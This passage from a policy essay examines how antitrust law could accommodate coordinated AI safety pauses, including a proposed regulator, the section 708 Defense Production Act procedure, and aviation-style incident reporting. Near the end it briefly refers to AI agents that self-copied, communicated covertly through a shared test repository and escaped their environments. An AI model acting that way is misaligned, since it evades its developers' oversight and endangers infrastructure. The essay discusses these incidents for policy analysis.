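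Unlike shipping lines, the companies could begin at once and their notice would stay secret, as under Latta's draft. The test also differs from the FMC's, which is whether an agreement raises costs or cuts service. Here, once the companies had proved their good faith and safety purpose, the Attorney General could stop the delay only by showing that it would probably increase AI security risks overall. The delay could therefore be lawful even if it made every subscription worse value.

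The bill would also make competition lawyers judge whether slowing down a model makes the world safer or more dangerous, which they are badly placed to do. Obernolte and Trahan co-sponsored the U.S. House of Representatives' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on the same day Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. Under the two bills together, the Commerce Department would know how dangerous a model was, and the Justice Department would know which companies had agreed to delay it. Neither bill, at least as summarised or introduced, would send notices of joint delays to the AI regulator.

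### Knowledge, access and capture

The case for giving one regulator both tasks is strongest when companies justify an agreement with a technical claim, because a regulator with test results can check it. The regulator would also monitor developers continuously, as the FMC monitors shipping lines. The FRONTIER Act would require assessors to report at least every six months, and privately held developers above a certain size to name every owner of 5 percent or more. The ownership disclosures would help an authority look for shareholdings between rivals.

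A single rulebook would also spare developers conflicting orders. The Supreme Court worried about this in *Credit Suisse*, and the same concern applies to AI. If a regulator told developers to discuss a new weakness before any of them released a fix, a jury shouldn't later treat the meeting as a conspiracy. But the regulator can prevent this by putting its instruction in writing, which doesn't require power over cartels.

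The main danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the regulatory adviser Eric Miller compared Amodei's plan to letting drug companies design the approval process for generic drugs. He thought that only rich companies could afford independent testing and that the rules would push out smaller firms and openly published models.

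Revenue thresholds address much of this concern. The ten-person start-up that Miller worries about wouldn't have to hire an assessor under the FRONTIER Act, and Baker Botts reports that Anthropic's framework would cover only companies that each year earn more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. The thresholds don't help a challenger that grows past them and faces a test its established rivals helped write.

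Safety advocates have the opposite fear, that developers will write rules too weak to bind them. In October, Zvi Mowshowitz accused Anthropic's policy team of putting the company's business interests before safety in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. The lawyer Charlie Bullock, whom he quotes, was less critical, calling the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns. Bullock suggested that Anthropic might have limited the shutdown power because a president could abuse it against a company he disliked. That risk is real because the Secretary of Commerce serves at the president's pleasure, and it would be greater if the Secretary could also approve one group of developers' agreement and reject another's.

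Shipping offers only weak evidence of capture, because a regulator that rarely goes to court may be timid or may have few harmful agreements to challenge. The FAA is a clearer warning. It let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and after two crashes killed 346 people, a House committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA's oversight had been grossly insufficient. The FRONTIER Act would require assessors to be independent of the industry and revoke their licences for serious failures. But developers would choose their own assessors, and would presumably pay them, which gives assessors a reason to be lenient.

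British experience also suggests that a regulator with many duties may leave cartels until last. A new AI regulator would have to hire testers, write rules and respond to incidents, and it would probably take years to build a team that could conduct a raid or judge a confession. Congress would do better to leave secret cartels with the Justice Department, whatever it decides about safety agreements.

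### A clause that preserves antitrust law

A new AI regulator might displace antitrust law by accident. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to adopt "widely-accepted" industry approaches to managing risk. Several of them might agree to wait 90 days before each release and call this an industry approach. If sued, they could argue under *Credit Suisse* that the Under Secretary supervised their risk management, that delaying a dangerous model was central to the Act, and that an antitrust verdict would conflict with the Act. This argument would be weak for an agreement on token prices but more plausible for one on release dates, especially if the regulator had praised the delay.

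Congress can stop sector regulation from displacing antitrust law with one sentence modelled on the 1996 telecoms law. The sentence has to mention antitrust specifically. The securities statutes preserved other legal remedies only in general terms, and the majority in *Credit Suisse* did not think this was enough to save the investors' case, though Justice Thomas, dissenting, did. Congress used the more specific wording in its 2010 reform of financial regulation. The clause for AI should add that the regulator's approval of a safety plan is no defence to a claim that competitors agreed on it. State law needs less attention in the FRONTIER Act, which already preserves state laws that apply to every industry.

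Such a clause would not expose a developer to antitrust liability for suspending its model on the Secretary of Commerce's orders, because obeying an order isn't an agreement with a rival. But the clause would conflict with a filing system like the one in shipping, which works by removing antitrust liability. Congress could have both by exempting only the conduct described in filed agreements and keeping the antitrust laws in force for everything else. It should also leave out the Shipping Act's bar on private suits over agreements that companies never filed.

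### Releases, compute and prices

An AI regulator would be best placed to judge whether a model had failed a test, how long a repair should take and whether a milder restriction would be enough. A court would most need help with these questions. The regulator could also arrange a slowdown without letting the companies bargain with one another, using a procedure like one in American aviation law. When an airport is badly congested, the FAA can set targets for reducing flights and then call a meeting open to all scheduled carriers. Each airline makes its offer to the FAA rather than to its rivals, and the FAA publishes a transcript within three business days. After such a meeting in August 2004, the FAA capped arrivals at Chicago O'Hare at 88 an hour for most of the day. An AI regulator could collect offers to delay releases in the same way and then set each developer's date itself, although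 it would have to keep some technical details out of the transcript.

The regulator could check how much compute a developer used for training and whether a proposed compute cap would reduce a particular danger. But it would have no special insight into whether developers had divided up cloud suppliers or agreed on what to pay for chips.

The regulator would be worst at policing collusion on prices. Safety tests don't show what a subscription should cost, and asking developers to file their fees could help them collude. Under the original Shipping Act, shipping lines had to file their prices publicly and charge what they had filed, so any member of a price agreement could see at once if another member was undercutting the agreed price. Congress ended that filing requirement in 1998 and let lines sign confidential contracts with their customers, which made secret discounts much easier.

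## AI safety bodies, alone or alongside a competition authority

Congress hasn't created an AI regulator, so the public officials who know most about frontier models are the ones who test them. They can help a competition authority judge whether a delay is justified, but they are badly placed to discover whether two developers agreed to it.

### What safety bodies can see and compel

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, access to new models before and after release. AI Central counts more than 40 evaluations, many before release. CAISI can measure how often a model breaks into a practice network, but it learns much less about when the developer meant to sell the model or what the developer has told its rivals. It can't demand access or delay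 a release. In late November, Tam still described the federal approach to AI safety as largely voluntary.

The UK AI Security Institute also depends on developers' consent. The two bodies jointly tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024, but neither could have required the test.

American states have more legal power but do little testing of their own. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical incidents to the state and to publish a safety framework, which describes the dangers they test for and what they will do about them. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

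| Body | What it sees | Legal power |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Models that developers submit | None over developers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers submit | None over developers |
| California's emergency office and attorney general | Safety frameworks and reports of critical incidents, normally within 15 days | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. |
| New York's financial services department and attorney general | Safety frameworks and reports of incidents within 72 hours | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. |
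| Independent auditors in Illinois | Whether a developer complies with the state's law | The law makes the audit compulsory. |
| Embedded evaluators such as METR | Whatever their contract with the developer allows | None |

Only the EU AI Office, among the bodies that supervise frontier models, can both demand technical documents and take a model off the market.

The published frameworks may be useful evidence about collusion. If a developer's framework commits it to stop training when a model can copy itself to another computer, and it stops because a model did so, it has its own reason for stopping, written down in advance. But if it stops when nothing in its framework called for it, and a rival stops in the same month, a competition authority has reason to ask why. In California the attorney general enforces both the AI law and the state's competition law, so the office that would look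 into collusion already has the frameworks.

### Whether a safety body could police collusion

Suppose two developers each hold back a new model for 26 weeks, saying it is too good at writing malware. A safety body tests both models and finds that only one is dangerous, and that its developer fixed the problem in five weeks. A competition authority would then know that one company had no safety reason to wait and that the other waited 21 weeks longer than it needed to, though this wouldn't prove that they had agreed to delay. A competition lawyer could hardly have worked this out from the companies' emails alone.

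The safety body couldn't easily take the case further because it has no cartel investigators. If it hired some, it would become a second competition authority with less experience than the existing one.

It would also put at risk the access that developers now grant voluntarily. The body itself might also carry information between rivals. According to AI Central, developers share evaluation results across the group, and a rival can learn something about an unreleased model from its score.

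A safety body may be too lenient toward a pacing agreement. People who join one are likely to worry about AI already. They would also be blamed if they approved a model that caused a disaster, but probably nobody would notice if they approved a delay that left subscribers waiting an extra six months for improvements. CAISI could also be too strict, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote American business.

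Private evaluators face sharper questions about independence. The American Conservative points out that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, receives part of its funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy. One of the foundation's founders, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. A rival's lawyers could use these ties to question METR's assessment if it were the only body vouching for the danger used to justify a joint delay, though the ties don't show that METR has ever distorted a finding.

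A safety body is therefore better suited to giving expert evidence than to deciding cases. A US statute already lets one agency certify a need while the competition authorities examine the agreement meant to meet it.

### How a section 708 agreement works

Section 708 of the US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets competitors cooperate under government supervision when the country's defence requires it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes that the section has no expiry date. As of August, most of the Act's other powers were due to lapse on 30 September 2026, according to the Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

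The statute, as printed in the U.S. Code, sets most of the procedure. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates these agreements, adds the details in its rules, eCFR's *Voluntary Agreements Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950* (1981).

1. **Threat.** The President finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence. He can hand the rest of the work to an official whom the Senate has confirmed. FEMA's rules call this official the sponsor.
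2. **Proposal.** The sponsor sends the Attorney General a document that states the purpose of the agreement, the facts behind the threat and the companies that would take part. The sponsor can't consult the companies until the Attorney General approves, after consulting the FTC.
3. **Drafting.** The sponsor chairs meetings to write the agreement, and announces them at least seven days ahead. The Attorney General and the FTC chairman, or their deputies, must attend. Anyone may send in written views, and someone makes a verbatim transcript.
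4. **Approval.** The sponsor certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC chairman, must then find that no agreement with "less anticompetitive effects" would reasonably achieve the purpose, and that it couldn't reasonably be achieved without an agreement either. Congress gets a copy of the agreement, and the Attorney General publishes the finding.
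5. **Monitoring.** The sponsor calls or approves every meeting to carry out the agreement, and a federal employee must be in the room. The companies keep all related records for five years, including messages among themselves, and promise in writing to let the sponsor, the Attorney General and the FTC inspect them.
6. **Ending.** The agreement expires after five years unless the officials repeat step 4. The Attorney General or the sponsor can end or change it at any time, and a company can leave by giving written notice.

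A company that follows these rules gets a defence against civil and criminal cases under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. This defence is much stronger than any letter the agencies can offer, because it also works against subscribers who sue for triple damages. But the company must prove that what it did fell within the agreement and that the government actively supervised it. The company loses the defence if the other side shows that it acted in order to violate the antitrust laws.

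The defence also covers the drafting meetings, even if the agreement discussed there never takes effect. It does not cover talks the companies held on their own before the government became involved, such as those among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind before September.

In practice, the head of the Antitrust Division carries out the Attorney General's role in this, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2021). A competition enforcer therefore decides whether a less restrictive agreement would be enough. The FTC chairman must be consulted but has no veto.

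### The pandemic agreement

In March 2020 the government needed masks, gowns and ventilators, and the companies that made and distributed them were competitors. One supplier might know that a hospital was about to run out, and another might have the stock. If they had agreed among themselves which hospitals each would supply, they would have been dividing a market.

President Trump delegated his section 708 powers for the pandemic that month, and FEMA became the sponsor. FEMA's *Meeting To Develop Pandemic Response; Voluntary Agreement* (2020) announced a public teleconference for 21 May. The Antitrust Division made the required finding in the Justice Department's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950*. The agreement took effect on 17 August, 88 days after that first meeting.

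The August agreement was a framework. To do anything specific under it, the companies needed a plan of action, and each plan needed its own finding from the Attorney General. FEMA (2020) announced the first plan, for protective equipment, on 8 December. FEMA's *Pandemic Response Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2021) records four more in May 2021, including one for diagnostic tests. A plan for healthcare supply chains followed in February 2022. According to the Federal Register (2020), the framework was due to run until 17 August 2025 unless ended or extended.

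The dates suggest a procedure that is careful but slow. Hospitals' shortage of protective equipment was worst in the spring of 2020, and the plan for that equipment arrived in December. The meetings were also less open than the statute's general rule implies. On 8 October 2021, FEMA (2021) announced two half-hour meetings that had already taken place, on 30 September and 7 October. The statute permits announcing a meeting afterward when the sponsor decides that it must be closed, for example to protect trade secrets. FEMA's *Defense Production Act Voluntary Agreement Report to Congress* (2021), which covers the agreement's first year, is dated 10 August 2021, more than seven months after that year ended.

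The second Trump administration has used section 708 for nuclear fuel and for munitions. On 11 June 2026 the President found that constraints in the munitions industry might threaten the national defence, and let the Secretary of War set up agreements among manufacturers. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, was unusually frank about the statute's purpose when he said the agreements would let companies "communicate and work together, essentially collude" (quoted in Roque 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*). Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reported that the effort had been under way for nine months.

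### A six-month limit on training

Suppose the four developers from the earlier example want to use section 708 for their last clause, which bars each of them for six months from training a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations.

The President would first have to find a threat to national defence. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so a swarm of agents that could shut down power stations would probably qualify, but a general worry that AI is moving too fast probably wouldn't. Politics may be the bigger obstacle. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within 72 hours of Amodei's essay. But he brought the companies together for an accord two weeks later, so he isn't opposed to organising the industry as such.

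The Secretary of Commerce would be the natural sponsor and would certify the danger. CAISI's director couldn't certify it because the statute requires a Senate-confirmed official, but CAISI could supply the evidence. Although a safety body can test a finished model before release, it can't test one that the limit prevents developers from building. CAISI would therefore have to extrapolate from smaller models, and its estimate might be badly wrong in either direction.

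The head of the Antitrust Division would then look for a milder agreement that served the same purpose. If CAISI thought that electricity companies needed ten weeks to repair the weaknesses that current models had found, the Division should refuse six months and offer ten weeks. It might also ask whether the developers could train the larger models but keep them off the open internet, and it would again need CAISI's help to know whether that was safe. The two kinds of authority complement each other well here, because the safety body understands the danger and the competition authority is used to distrusting companies that want to compete less.

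The Division must also consider whether any agreement is needed. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Woodward suggested in September that existing law already allowed some coordination on safety. He could therefore reject a section 708 agreement on warnings and common tests as unnecessary. Existing law probably does forbid a joint limit on training, but the developers would still have to explain why each couldn't stop on its own.

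Some information should stay out of the meetings. The developers don't need to discuss prices, discounts, customers or release dates to limit training, and the agreement should say so, because the statute doesn't list forbidden subjects. Compute is harder to exclude, since somebody has to check that each developer is below the limit. But FEMA's rules allow a single company to meet the sponsor just to hand over information, without a public notice, as long as copies go promptly to the Attorney General, the FTC and FEMA. Each developer could report its training runs to the Commerce Department in this way, and the Department could tell the others only whether everyone had complied.

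Developers now decide what to show CAISI, but under section 708 they would have to give it access to all records related to the agreement as a condition of their protection. CAISI would need those records to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary work for customers.

The agreement would have to specify the six months, because the statute allows up to five years. An extension should require a new certificate and a new finding, based on new tests. The Attorney General could also end the limit early, for example if the electricity companies finished their repairs in week eight.

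Section 708 permits developers to agree to limit model size but does nothing to enforce the limit. Any developer could leave the agreement on written notice, and the statute has no penalty for one that secretly trains a larger model. That developer wouldn't be breaking antitrust law either, since it is competing. Government supervision would help the other developers find out sooner.

The main practical problem is delay. If the pandemic is a guide, a limit that developers first discuss in January might not start until April, when the training run that raised concern could be over. The government could instead approve a framework in advance, with a list of participants, inspection rights and forbidden subjects. It would then need only a plan of action after a failed test. But FEMA's first plan took almost four months after its framework, so officials would have to draft most of the plan beforehand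 too.

### Legal doubts about using section 708 for a slowdown

A subscriber who sued over the limit would argue that section 708 was never meant to reduce output. Until 2009 the statute described its purpose as developing preparedness programmes and expanding production. Congress then replaced that wording with a broader phrase about providing for the national defence, which helps the developers. But FEMA's rules still use the old wording, the section's title still mentions expanding production, and the agreements on medical supplies, munitions and nuclear fuel all aimed to increase supply. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* points out that there are no published decisions on what the defence protects, so the judge would have little precedent to use.

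The participants must also be "reasonably representative" of the industry or a segment of it. The four developers could argue that they are the segment that trains the largest models. A smaller company that expected to pass 10²⁷ operations next year might object that it should have been included when they chose that number.

The most serious objection is that an administration could use section 708 to shelter companies it liked, because the sponsor and the Attorney General both answer to the President, who also makes the first finding. According to Mondaq, there are no known reports of an Attorney General ever refusing a proposed agreement. Mondaq suggests this may be because officials fix the problems before they ask for final approval, but outsiders can't tell a careful review from a perfunctory one if both always end in approval. Publishing CAISI's evidence, with dangerous details removed,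 would help, because other scientists could then say whether the danger justified the delay.

### Hanley and Rao's plan for safety talks

In October 2026, Hanley and Rao proposed a way to structure AI safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". They reject an antitrust exemption and evidently don't expect much from the officials now in charge. Using Section 708 requires confidence in those same officials, but it provides companies with a defence in court. Hanley and Rao's structure requires less confidence in officials and provides companies with less legal protection.

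That may be enough for warnings and shared tests, which probably need no exemption. Good rules for such meetings would make it harder for developers to move from discussing malware to discussing launch dates.

Suppose the talks succeed, and the developers' scientists conclude that every company should stop training for ten weeks. Without an exemption, the companies can't safely promise one another to stop. Even if they all stop without promising, a plaintiff will cite the meeting as evidence that they agreed. They would have to ask the government to order the pause.

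### Shared safety reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United crew had nearly made the same mistake in the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. The FAA generally can't use a report to punish the pilot, except for accidents and crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Since 2007 airlines have also pooled flight data through MITRE, a nonprofit. An airline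 can compare itself with the industry but not with a named competitor.

AI developers could copy much of this without asking for an exemption. The American Conservative describes how the agents in July's attack communicated through a software repository that their test environments shared. A neutral body could have told every developer within days to check for the same weakness, without naming OpenAI or mentioning any model's release date. The separation between NASA and the FAA is worth copying too. CAISI could receive the reports, since it has no power to punish anyone, and the competition authorities could make sure that the reports contained no commercial information.

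However, anonymity would be much harder to preserve than in aviation. Dozens of airlines fly similar aircraft, so a report about a confusing instruction could come from any of them. There are only about five leading AI developers, so a rival could often guess whose model had misbehaved, and learn that an unreleased model existed and roughly what it could do. The neutral body could hold the report back until the model was released, but by then another developer's agents might have escaped in the same way.
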